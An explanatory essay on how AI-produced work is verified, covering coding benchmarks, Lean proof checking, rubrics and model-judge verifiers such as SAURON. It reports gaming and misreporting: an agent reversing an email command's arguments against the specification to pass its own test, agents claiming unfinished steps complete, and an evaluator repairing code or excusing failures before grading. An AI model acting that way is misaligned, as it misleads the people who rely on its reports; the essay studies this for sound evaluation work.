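A correct test can still leave out much of what a project's developers want. METR, an AI evaluation organisation, had an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 issues from two large open-source projects (*Research Update*, 2025). The original developers had taken 1.3 hours on average to resolve them. The agent's code passed the developers' tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points either way.

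METR's staff then read 15 of the submissions, including four that had passed the tests, and found none ready to merge. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one had an error in its main function. Except for errors in the main function, these problems were about as common in submissions that passed as in those that failed. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a submission that had passed, about a third of the time the whole task would take. These submissions were therefore useful, but someone who saw only their test scores would have thought them complete.

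The study could only suggest a problem, because it had just four passing submissions and no project maintainers among its reviewers. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is much stronger evidence. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written patches (small code changes) for 95 issues, without knowing who had written each patch. The patches came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

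The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. After this correction, maintainers would still not merge about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the tests, and 35 points lower without the correction.

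Reviewers rejected patches mainly for poor code quality, damage to other code, or failure to fix the issue. Only code quality is clearly outside what the tests were meant to check. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the test score rose substantially, but the share of patches that reviewers accepted hardly rose. For many issues, the earlier model's patch failed the tests, while the later model's passed them and was rejected only for code quality.

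METR found few cases of tests rejecting good patches. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected solution for only one issue, though 27 issues are too few to establish the rate. This result isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 59.4%, because OpenAI examined the problems most likely to have faulty tests and counted faults in the tests, while METR counted good patches that the tests had rejected. The two counts can differ because a patch that fails an unfair test may also be wrong.

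The comparison put the agents at a disadvantage by giving them one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review. It also favored them, because METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which had been a fault in all four passing submissions in the earlier study. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems, and newer models may avoid them. Even so, the tests can't verify that a patch is ready to merge, because they would pass both a tidy patch and a messy one.

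### When an agent keeps building on its own code

The human fixes in METR's second study changed about 17 lines each. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, November 2026) applies tests to much longer work. The benchmark has 69 tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 steps, with 574 steps in total. Each step is a request that a developer might make, has a limit of two to four hours, and starts from the code the agent left after the previous step. One task is to write an interpreter for version 5.1 of the programming language Lua and then upgrade it, version by version, to 5.5.

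The benchmark takes each instruction and its tests from the same existing source wherever possible, to avoid the mismatches that OpenAI found. The Lua task uses the published specification and its official test suite, and a task to migrate an old web application uses the recorded behaviour of the original. The tests use only the program's external interface, such as its command line or file format, so the agent can organise the internal code as it likes. Agents can often run some public tests while they work, but most of the tests that count towards the score are hidden. Experienced engineers reviewed every task twice, and the benchmark's makers tried to find ways to cheat their own tests.

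A fixed set of tests would not have been enough for these chains. Most verifiers repeat earlier checks, so an agent that breaks an old feature generally fails the new step. But some of the answers the earlier tests expect become wrong. Lua 5.3 added a new kind of number that changes some results, so a test for 5.2 could reject a correct 5.3 interpreter. Someone has to review the old tests and decide which requirements still hold.

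The best of nine models, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8% of the steps but completed every step in only 18.5% of its runs. For 38 of the 69 tasks, no model completed every step in any run. If each step had an independent 56.8% chance of passing, a model would complete an eight-step task about 1% of the time, so the failures are clearly clustered. Across all the models, a step passed 70.2% of the time when the previous step had passed and 14.1% when it had failed. Errors carried over from earlier steps could explain this difference, but so could some tasks being harder throughout. Separating the two explanations would require starting each step from a correct solution to the previous ones, which Zeng and colleagues leave for later work.

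The agents' own tests were a poor substitute for the hidden ones. In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 built a web-page layout engine that passed every public test but gave some elements the wrong size. Two public tests covered that kind of layout, compared with 22 hidden tests. In another run, Qwen 3.8 Max violated the specification by reversing the arguments of an email command to pass a test it had written itself. An agent that misreads the specification will put the same misreading into its tests. In successful runs, agents more often compared the program with something independent, such as another implementation or the original application's behaviour.

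On average, an agent's claim to have finished a step was very weak evidence that the step was correct. When agents reported a step complete and mentioned no problem, it still failed the hidden tests 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all steps. For Claude Opus 5.5 the failure rate after such reports was 26%, still far too high to skip the tests.

Scoring every step also shows roughly where a project went wrong. Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Before the Rollout Ends* that when only the final result is scored, an agent that found the faulty part of a program but didn't finish gets the same zero as one that browsed unrelated files. They had a model score unfinished attempts instead. Its ranking of two attempts agreed with the final tests only about 60–65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

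Longer tasks are also more likely to contain a faulty test. If 3% of steps had a test that rejected some correct solutions, about 22% of eight-step tasks would contain at least one such test, and a single unfair rejection makes the agent fail the whole task. Zeng and colleagues accept that some faults may remain despite the reviews. OpenAI found faulty tests among the problems that o3 kept failing, so the 38 unsolved tasks are the natural place to look for them.

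### Tests for work with an open specification

The benchmark can use hidden tests to check agents' work over sixty hours because other people had already defined the correct behaviour. Lua's designers wrote a specification and an accompanying test suite, but most new projects have neither.

A test can safely rely only on details that the specification sets. Suppose a company asks an agent for a program that matches invoices to payments, and leaves the design to the agent. Someone writing a test in advance can't know whether the program will have a web page or a command line, what its functions will be called, or how it will mark an unmatched invoice. A test written for one particular design will reject good programs that are built differently, as the `get_annotation` test did, while a test that has to work with any design can check only that the program starts and accepts a file. The company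 can avoid this problem by specifying the interface and the expected outputs, but then it has done part of the design work itself.

The number of situations to test also grows quickly. A program with ten on-or-off settings has 1,024 combinations, and each can be tested with different invoices. Because different designs fail in different places, the Qwen team has an agent inspect each finished project and devise its own checks. This method introduces errors of its own.

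*The Verification Horizon* observes that people often can't state everything they expect until a counterexample exposes an omission. The company might learn that one payment can cover three invoices only after the program has left all three unpaid. A programmer can then add a test that will catch the same failure if it happens again. The test suite may be very good after a few years of use, but the company has to decide whether to trust the program before most of those tests exist.

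## Mathematical proof and formal checking

A test suite runs a program on some of its possible inputs and reveals little about the others. A mathematical proof covers every case. For example, a few lines show that the sum of any two even numbers is even, although nobody could try all the pairs. Mathematicians traditionally check a proof by reading it, which is slow and sometimes fails. The Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra, attracted many claimed proofs, including ones by the well-known mathematicians Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner. SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* reports that all of them contained subtle errors.

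A proof assistant is software that checks proofs mechanically. Much recent AI mathematics uses Lean, a programming language in which people and AI systems can write theorems and their proofs.

### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean proof is a piece of code that builds a result out of earlier results, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows the rules of logic. One of the basic rules looks like this:

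$$\frac{\Gamma \vdash f : A \to B \qquad \Gamma \vdash a : A}{\Gamma \vdash f\,a : B}$$

Γ is the list of current assumptions. Above the line, *f* is a proof that *A* implies *B*, and *a* is a proof of *A*. Below the line, the combination *f a* is a proof of *B*. If *a* proves anything other than *A*, the kernel rejects the step.

To prove that the sum of two even numbers, *m* = *a* + *a* and *n* = *b* + *b*, is even, the author has to supply a number *c* for which *m* + *n* = *c* + *c*. The author supplies *c* = *a* + *b* and cites the laws that allow numbers to be added in any order. The kernel then confirms that those laws exist, that they apply here, and that they give the required equation.

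Few people write proofs in this much detail themselves. Most use commands that search for the small steps, and language models now write much of the code. Neither the commands nor the models have to be reliable, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. The finished proof is a certificate in the sense of NP, and someone has written down the relation used to check it.

A proof's length affects the kernel's checking much less than a human reader's. Each step can use only the results it names, so the kernel checks it against those results and can ignore the rest. In the earlier example of a 200-part project, a list of links between the parts greatly reduced the work of checking, but only if the list was complete. In Lean, the list has to be complete, because a step with a missing link fails. A longer proof still takes more computing time, but the kernel checks every step equally strictly.

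Writing the formal proof used to take the most work. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a project to formalize the prime number theorem, which concerns how quickly primes thin out among larger numbers. Its organizers mapped every statement in the proof, and software engineers with a few free hours at the weekend volunteered to prove one at a time. AI has since made this work much faster. *When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao wrote that AI was finishing almost every task he set in a number theory project within hours. Only weeks earlier, the same kind of task took weeks for volunteers who knew both Lean and number theory.

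### What the kernel leaves to people

The kernel checks that a proof proves the statement written in the file. A company blog post by noze, *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, lists three ways a proof that passes this check can still fall short of proving the theorem in the title.

The file may contain extra axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, relies on three standard axioms, but an author can declare others, including the conclusion the file is supposed to prove. The author may also have left a gap, marked `sorry`, and built the rest of the proof on it. Both problems are easy to find because a single command lists every unproved statement a theorem depends on.

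The third problem is that the formal statement may not mean what people think it means. The statement "every even prime number greater than two is a perfect square" is true because there are no such primes, and the kernel would accept a proof of it. A conjecture whose formal version contains contradictory conditions is true for the same reason, but the contradiction may be hard to notice if it is spread over pages of definitions.

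In January 2026, Lean users discussed a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions (Lean community, *Zulip Chat Archive*, 2026). One user, Tomas Skrivan, looked up the formal statement that the claim relied on and thought it was wrong. He remembered the collection it came from as mostly AI-generated. He pointed to a quantity *T* that the file defined as a real number. If *T* is how long a solution has to last, the formal statement covers only a finite time and is much weaker than the original problem, which concerns all future time.

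The kernel is therefore a partial verifier. It checks whether the argument is valid, but people still have to check the specification, which is usually far shorter than the proof. One Lean project formalizes a proof of Sendov's conjecture, a statement about polynomials. Tao had explained the proof on his blog. The project's page on Reservoir, a catalogue of Lean packages, directs readers who want to check what the project proves to a separate 87-line file that states the theorem. The file imports only Mathlib and introduces no definitions of its own, so readers have little else to inspect.

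The kernel can also contain bugs. Release notes from Lean (2026) describe one that Patrick Hulin found in July 2026 with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug could let a malicious program running alongside the kernel get any statement accepted, but it did not affect the tool Lean recommends for checking untrusted proofs.

A second, worse bug that month did get past the recommended tool. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. The kernel accepted it because of a fault in how it handled certain definitions. According to the postmortem quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the developers released a fix one hour after they received a report of the bug. An independent checker called nanoda did not have this bug, but Kumar showed how one false proof could exploit it together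 with a separate bug in nanoda (Lean, 2026).

A second checker written by other people makes a false positive much less likely, but someone trying to deceive both can look for a fault in each. Kernel bugs are easier to handle than faulty tests because the kernel is small, a proof of an obviously false statement shows conclusively that something is wrong, and one repair protects every later proof.

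### Two counterexamples

Even without a proof assistant, some mathematical results are far easier to check than others. In 2026 AI systems refuted two conjectures that had been open for decades, and one refutation took far more work to confirm than the other.

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that turn a list of numbers into another list using polynomials. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches or squeezes space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can reverse the first. In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample that Claude Fable 5 had found. The formula is 216 characters long, according to NDTV's *AI Cracks 87-Year-Old Math Mystery That Had Stumped Mathematicians Since 1939* (2026):

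$$\begin{aligned}F(x,y,z)=\big(&(1+xy)^3z+y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy),\\ &y+3x(1+xy)^2z+3xy^2(4+3xy),\\ &2x-3x^2y-x^3z\big)\end{aligned}$$

Routine algebra shows that the determinant is −2 everywhere, and substitution shows that the map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. A reader can do the substitution by hand. At the second point, *xy* is −3/2 and 1 + *xy* is −1/2, so the first coordinate of the result is −13/16 + 9/16, or −1/4. Similar arithmetic gives zero for the other two coordinates.

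In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), published the day after Alpöge's post, Tao calls checking the counterexample an extremely quick verification. He concludes that a brute-force search for the formula would have been very unlikely to succeed. For a map of this degree, 1,329 coefficients of the determinant have to vanish, while a typical polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. The conjecture remains open in two dimensions.

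The second conjecture, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946, concerns how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He believed that the largest possible number grows only barely faster than *n*. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved this by constructing sets with at least

$$n^{1+\varepsilon}$$

such pairs, where *ε* is a fixed number above zero and the sets can be as large as one likes. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* gives an estimate by the mathematician Will Sawin that the gain is about one percent more pairs for each doubling of the number of points.

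This is also a counterexample, but nobody can check it by plugging in numbers. The conjecture describes how the count grows as *n* increases without limit, so no single set of points could contradict it. The model had to give a recipe for infinitely many sets and prove that it always works. The proof uses algebraic number theory, which few specialists in this kind of geometry know well.

OpenAI asked outside mathematicians to check the result. Nine of them published a shorter version of the proof, with comments, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom et al., 2026). One of the nine, Daniel Litt, knew the relevant number theory and soon convinced himself that the proof was correct. Another, the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers, wrote that he lacked the background to assess it in detail. Sawin simplified the proof to need only one prime number, where the model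 had used several.

The condensed argument takes only a few pages for a reader with graduate-level number theory. Victor Wang, another of the nine, credits this for the relatively smooth check. He thinks people might have been less willing to spend time on the details of a somewhat longer argument. Verification that depends on a famous problem attracting good volunteers is fragile. Melanie Matchett Wood adds that looking only at this success ignores all the times AI has wrongly claimed a proof. She expects it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to produce a correct one.

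The proof now also has formal versions. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes one in 14,831 lines of Lean. It assumes two older theorems without proving them, and its makers compared the wording of both with the original sources by hand. An independent version by a system called Aleph Prover has about 33,000 lines and assumes the same two theorems. Both versions show that the disproof is correct if the older theorems are. This is very good evidence, because mathematicians have relied on those theorems for decades.

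How much work it took to check an answer depended on the answer's form as well as on how hard it was to find. Experts had to hunt for subtle errors in claimed proofs of the Jacobian conjecture, whereas checking the counterexample took only some algebra. Similarly, one crash confirms a software bug, but a claim that a program has no bugs usually needs a long argument.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, is about where the zeta function equals zero. It has important consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced that he had proved it with Claude. He released the proof as 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with a four-page note and no conventional paper. Reading it at one line per second for eight hours a day would take about 600 days.

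The formal check took one day. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the statement and the proof were correct, in a joint declaration quoted by Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a record of his checks. He compiled every file, rechecked the steps with the kernel, and found that the main theorems used only the three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). He then ran independent checkers. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that nanoda accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and another checker, con-leche, in just over three. A third initially stopped before finishing five files because they exceeded a limit on computing steps, but accepted them once he raised the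 limit.

The checks also dealt with the two weaknesses described above. To guard against kernel bugs, the communities used several checkers, two of which come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. Such a guarantee is possible because correctness has an exact definition for a proof checker, as it did not for the invoice-matching program in the previous section. The checkers also worked on an inert export of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

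To guard against a misleading statement, they confirmed that Alpöge had proved the version of the hypothesis already in Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll had described that version more than a year earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have chosen wording that was easier to prove. Sutherland also tested whether the result could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, which is a good way to expose a faulty definition.

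Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* argues that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at once. An error in Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis could also make it wrong, but the definition is short and many people have now examined it. The proof is about as certain to be correct as anything in this area can be.

The computer check of Alpöge's proof was unusually fast compared with mathematicians' review of a rival proof. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Masullo had shared it with other mathematicians months before, and they were still working through it after Alpöge's proof had passed the computer check. The comparison is a little unfair to the mathematicians because Masullo had not finished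 writing, but the computers also had a far longer argument to check.

Official recognition will take longer. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. In December, International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the institute had not decided whether Alpöge could receive the prize. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said the rules dated from "a pre-AI era".

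Nobody fully understands the proof yet. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge, the proof's author, acknowledges that he does not follow all of its arguments, and that researchers are trying to turn the code into explanations that specialists can read.

### What happens after a proof passes

The essay *Mathematics in the age of AI* by Tao (2026) explains why mathematicians want more than a correct proof. He starts with the simple goal of solving as many open problems as possible and keeps finding ways to meet it that would disappoint everyone. Each repair adds a stage, until he has five:

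1. Generation: someone or something finds a proof.
2. Verification: a person or program confirms that it is correct.
3. Exposition: someone explains it so that other mathematicians can follow.
4. Publication and acceptance: the community studies the result and starts to use it.
5. Canonicalization: the result enters textbooks, often with a better proof than the first one.

Machines now do much of the first two. The First Proof project tests AI on research problems whose solutions nobody has posted online. In its second round, human experts graded attempts by four AI systems at ten problems. For seven of them, at least one system produced an acceptable solution, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. But a mathematician who ran the same four systems on an unsolved problem could get four different arguments and would still have to check which, if any, was right.

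Formal checking can settle that question when someone has translated the argument into Lean. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* shows one way people and machines currently divide this work. AI generated the arguments, OpenAI's staff helped write the manuscripts and formalize the proofs, and the company takes responsibility for their correctness. Many other AI proofs have no such backing. Tao notes that a website of problems posed by Erdős has dozens of AI-generated submissions, many of them probably correct. In a substantial number of cases, no expert has volunteered to vouch for them, and some submitters say they are not qualified to judge.

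AI systems have a mixed record on exposition. Tao finds that AI-written proofs often explain trivial steps at length and new ideas too briefly. He also worries about prose that is too smooth. When human authors struggle with a step, they usually leave signs of it, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, so readers learn where to slow down. Prose that makes every step look equally easy lacks these signs, which makes a proof harder to learn from and probably harder for a human referee to check.

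The Jacobian counterexample needed this stage even though it was trivial to verify. The formula looked to Tao like "a massive miracle". Other mathematicians found a geometric explanation, and Tao rewrote it to leave as little unexplained as he could.

Publication and acceptance still depend on people. Tao thinks AI could save referees time by screening submissions for missing references or inadequate verification, but he does not believe journals can do without human referees. Referees also have to judge whether a result matters, which the kernel cannot do because it accepts any correctly proved theorem, however trivial. In his comments on the unit distance disproof, Thomas Bloom gives a qualified yes to the question of whether it has taught mathematicians anything new about the problem. He says it shows that number theory has more to offer geometry than people suspected, though it provides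 no powerful new geometric tools.

Tao considers canonicalization the slowest and most valuable stage, and the one AI can speed up least, because it requires broad agreement about which results matter and how best to present them. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) summarizes his view that AI is already strong at generation and improving quickly at verification, while the other stages still need sustained human involvement.

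He predicts that proofs will arrive faster than anyone can verify them, verified proofs faster than anyone can explain them, and readable papers faster than volunteers can referee them. Formal checking can clear the verification backlog, as it did for the Riemann hypothesis in a day, but that will leave more correct proofs for people to explain and referee.

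## Rubrics, model judges and agents that inspect the work

Computers could check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a day because Mathlib already contained an exact statement of it, but nobody has an exact statement of what makes a market study good. GDPval avoids needing one by asking experts which of two finished pieces they prefer, without telling them whether a person or a model produced each one. The experts can consider qualities that nobody thought to write down. But these comparisons are slow, the experts often disagree, and a preference alone doesn't show what is wrong with the losing piece.

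The other common approach is a rubric, a list of separately graded criteria for one task. It replaces "is this report good?" with narrower questions, such as whether the market-size figure matches the cited source, whether the financial model includes shipping costs, and whether the report considers staying out of the market. Each question has a yes-or-no answer, and graders can see which criteria they disagree about. A rubric is still a partial verifier, because faults that nobody listed don't lower the report's score.

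### A rubric with a tree of criteria

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, has some of the most detailed rubrics. It asks AI agents to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers by writing all the code from scratch. Reproducing each paper would take an expert at least several days. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 criteria, or about 416 per paper.

Each rubric is a tree. At the top is a general requirement, for example that the agent has reproduced the paper's core contributions. Below it is a branch for each contribution, and the branches keep dividing until an expert who knows the paper could check each item in less than 15 minutes. The items at the ends of the branches either pass or fail. Every item above them receives a weighted average of the scores directly below it:

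$$s = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of an item and $w_i$ is its weight. Suppose the rubric for a market study weights sources at 2, the financial model at 3 and the recommendation at 5. A study that scores 100% on sources, 67% on the model and 40% on the recommendation gets 60% overall.

Averaging gives credit for partly successful work, but it can hide a fatal fault. If the estimate of what customers will pay makes up a tenth of the financial-model branch, getting it wrong lowers the study's score by three points out of 100, even if the right estimate would reverse the recommendation. The weights therefore matter a great deal, and Starace and colleagues set them by hand, by each item's importance rather than its difficulty.

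Starace and colleagues grade whether the code looks correct, whether it ran, and whether its results match those of the paper the agent is trying to replicate. Matching results would be enough to show that an agent had succeeded, but grading only the results would give zero to an agent that got most of the way. Grading only the code is about 85% cheaper, because nobody has to run it and there are fewer criteria to grade. However, when they tried this with OpenAI's o1 model, the scores had only a 0.48 correlation with those from full grading. In the full version, they run each submission on a fresh computer before grading it, which separates results that the code produces from numbers the agent typed in.

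An original author of each paper helped write its rubric, and each rubric took several weeks. These authors had a large advantage because they had already done the research and knew what the right results looked like. A company that wanted an equally detailed rubric for a four-week market study might spend as long on the rubric as on the study, and nobody it could ask would already know the answer.

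### A model as the grader

Even with a finished rubric, an expert needed tens of hours to grade one submission. Starace and colleagues therefore built a model judge that grades each criterion separately. For each one, the model receives the paper, the full rubric and the agent's submission. Submissions are often too long for the model to read in full, so it ranks the files by relevance and reads the top ten. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, grading a submission costs about $66.

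They tested the judge by comparing its verdicts with those of human experts, using the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If the aim is to find failed criteria, precision *P* is the share of the judge's "fail" verdicts that the experts agree with, and recall *R* is the share of the experts' "fail" verdicts that the judge also gives. F1 is 1 only when both are perfect. Starace and colleagues averaged the F1 scores for the two verdicts, pass and fail, so random guessing scored 0.49. GPT-4o scored 0.73 and o3-mini scored 0.83. The researchers considered o3-mini a reasonable stand-in for a human grader.

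That is a fair description if the judge's errors are random, because many of them cancel out over hundreds of criteria, but errors in the same direction don't. A judge that is too lenient toward everyone may still rank the submissions correctly, but its scores will be too high.

Accuracy figures for judges measure agreement with human labels or existing tests, so a judge that repeats the human experts' mistakes will score higher than one that corrects them. Judges also get no credit for noticing a serious fault that the rubric doesn't cover.

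### Checking each claim before it counts

A judge that reads only an agent's final answer must rely on the agent's own report for much of what happened, whereas a verifier agent can check the evidence directly. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes one such verifier, SAURON, developed at Scale AI. It inspects both the trace and the state, meaning the files, accounts and other records as the agent left them.

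In one example, a user asks an assistant to track February spending and update a report on a house fund. The assistant replies that it has updated the report. The trace behind this short reply contains 51 events, and the rubric for the task has 30 criteria. SAURON grades the work as follows:

1. A small model groups criteria that are likely to need the same evidence. It also writes a brief summary of the task to guide the search, but the summary doesn't count as evidence.
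2. An investigator takes one group of criteria and looks for evidence with small queries. For example, it might search the trace for an account lookup and then open only that event.
3. The investigator submits each finding as a claim with an exact location, such as a claim that the saved report puts Amazon spending at $1,147.
4. An evidence verifier opens that location and checks the claim. Software compares exact values. If a claim needs interpretation, a separate model call judges it after seeing only the claim and the cited passage. Rejected claims go back to the investigator with a reason.
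5. The investigator proposes a verdict on each criterion. Another check accepts the verdict only if the verified claims support it, and saves the evidence as a receipt.

In the example, the trace shows Amazon spending of $1,832.48 in the account data, so the report fails that criterion. If the investigator runs out of time or computing budget before deciding, the criterion counts as unmet.

The receipts let a human reviewer who doubts a verdict open the few places it cites without searching the whole trace. This works well for a wrong total, but less well for a criterion that covers every item in a long list, because the evidence also has to show that the investigator looked at all of them. For larger groups of criteria, SAURON uses another model call to check this.

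Sanayei and colleagues tested SAURON and four other verifiers on 100 episodes in which Claude Opus 4.8 handled requests such as auditing a user's subscriptions. Human annotators had labelled 2,586 criteria and judged about 30% of them unmet. F1 here measures how well a verifier finds the unmet criteria. All the verifiers in the table used GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Verifier | What it can inspect besides the final answer | F1 | Cost per episode |
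|---|---|---|---|
| SAURON | state and trace | 0.96 | $2.98 |
| Gandalf | state | 0.92 | $3.88 |
| Archipelago | changes to the state | 0.92 | $20.58 |
| Autorubric | nothing | 0.65 | $0.76 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | state and trace | 0.52 | $2.35 |

SAURON accepted about 3% of the unmet criteria and rejected about 2% of the met ones. Autorubric, which reads only the final answer, accepted about a sixth of the unmet criteria and rejected nearly a third of the met ones. It never scored above 0.70 with any of the eight models Sanayei and colleagues tried. Access to the evidence is not enough either. Agent-as-a-Judge, which follows a fixed procedure designed for programming tasks, could inspect as much as SAURON and did worst.

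Good verification of this kind can be very cheap. SAURON scored 0.91 with GPT-5.6 Luna, a much smaller model, at a cost of about eight cents per episode. Gandalf's score with the larger model was close to that but cost nearly four dollars. However, these jobs were fairly small, with half of the runs using no more than 20 tool calls, and a market study could need far more.

### Planted faults and real ones

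Agents don't make every kind of mistake often enough for a good test, so Sanayei and colleagues also planted some. They created 637 pairs of episodes, each with a faulty version and a matching clean one. In some faulty versions they deleted a tool call the result depended on. In others they changed a saved value or added a claim that the agent had done something it had not. SAURON caught 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean versions. Autorubric caught 51% and raised false alarms on 68%, so it flagged clean versions more often than faulty ones. When Autorubric received the full trace, it caught 84% and raised false alarms on 13%.

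The 97% probably overstates how well SAURON would find unfamiliar mistakes, because each planted fault came with a criterion written to detect it, and nobody can write a criterion for a mistake they haven't thought of. SAURON scored much lower on TRAIL, a benchmark of 148 traces from other agents in which people had marked real errors. On traces from general assistant tasks, it found 73% of the error locations, but got both the location and the type of error right for only 44%. On software traces, these figures were 43% and 10%. It still did better than the two rival judges on every measure. In this test, SAURON had only the traces, so it couldn't compare them with the final state.

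Sanayei and colleagues also removed parts of SAURON to see which mattered, using a mixed set of 860 verdicts. Removing access to the trace lowered F1 by 0.15, while removing claim checking lowered it by only 0.03 and made grading 40% cheaper. Most of the benefit therefore came from access to the trace. Claim checking might matter more against an agent that has learned to plant misleading text for its grader, but the study did not test this.

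### How 98% becomes 59%

Two people had independently labelled each of the 2,586 criteria and agreed on 95% of them, and a senior annotator settled the rest. SAURON agreed with the final labels on 97.5%. It seems to be about as accurate as one annotator, and no more accurate, because two annotators who each matched the final labels 97.5% of the time and erred independently would agree with each other on about 95%.

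SAURON disagreed with the final labels on 65 criteria, and all but three of these disagreements were over how to read the criterion. One criterion required the report to give a billing date as May 22, 2026. The report gave "May 22" without the year, so SAURON failed it, but the annotators accepted it. Another required the report to state debt payments of $2,040. SAURON accepted two separate payments that added up to this amount, but the annotators did not.

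A more capable model would not settle such cases, because the evidence was already clear. More precise criteria would help, but they take longer to write and can reject good work for trivial reasons, as the overly strict software tests did.

An accuracy of 97.5% or 98% sounds high, but a long piece of work has many criteria. Suppose a verifier judges each of 26 criteria correctly 98% of the time, and its errors are independent. The chance that it gets all of them right is

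$$0.98^{26} \approx 0.59$$

so 41% of its gradings contain at least one wrong verdict. To get every verdict right in 95% of gradings, it would need to be right on 99.8% of the criteria. With a rubric as long as the average one in PaperBench, a verifier that was right on 98% of the criteria would produce a fully correct grading about once in 4,500 attempts. Real errors tend to cluster, for instance when several criteria share an ambiguous phrase, so fully correct gradings would be more common than these figures suggest.

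The effect of one wrong verdict depends on how the company uses the grade. If the 26 criteria have equal weight, one mistake changes the score by about four points, which does little harm when the company is choosing between studies that are twenty points apart. But if the company accepts only studies that pass every criterion, this verifier will reject 41% of flawless ones. It will also accept about 1% of studies that fail exactly one criterion, because it would have to miss that failure and judge the other 25 criteria correctly. An all-or-nothing rule therefore produces many false negatives and few false positives, as in Christiano's strategy of sending unclear work back, but it doesn't catch faults that the rubric leaves out.

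### An evaluator that writes its own checklist

People wrote the rubrics for PaperBench and led the writing of those SAURON used. That isn't practical for a team that wants to grade thousands of different software projects. *The Verification Horizon* describes how the Qwen team had the verifier write the rubric as well as grade the work. The verifier receives the specification and a finished repository, the complete set of a project's files. It turns the specification into a checklist, tests the program against each item, and gives an overall mark.

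The team tested the evaluator on 104 projects, each with up to four programs written by different models. They checked how often the program the evaluator scored highest also did best on the original project's tests. With an early version of the instructions, a Qwen-Plus model's top-scored program did best on those tests 57.9% of the time.

The evaluator failed in several recurring ways. Sometimes it read the code without running it, or wrote a few tests that were too simple to find anything. It also tended to test functions individually without starting the whole program, so a project that crashed on launch could get a good mark. Sometimes it repaired the code before grading it, which hid the faults, ran the tests that came with the program instead of writing its own, or excused a failed test by arguing that the program's behaviour was acceptable. It could read so much code that it lost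 track of what it was checking.

After the team changed the instructions to prevent these failures, the evaluator picked the best program 67.4% of the time. An even more detailed version, with long lists of forbidden commands, lowered this to 59.6%. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model they tried, reached 70.4% with the better instructions. On average, its picks scored about five points out of 100 below the best program. Since a correct pick loses nothing, its wrong picks must have averaged about 18 points below it.

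The improvement from better instructions may be smaller than it looks. In a separate comparison, what appears to be the same Qwen model with the same instructions scored 62.6%. Results for the newer Qwen 3.7 Plus varied between runs by as much as ten points in either direction. However, the evaluator's ranking of all the programs moved closer to the tests' ranking with each of the first four versions, which is other evidence that the changes helped.

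All these figures measure how closely the evaluator agrees with the original tests. If the evaluator finds a real fault that the tests miss, that may count as a mistake, so the figures can't show whether it improves on the tests.

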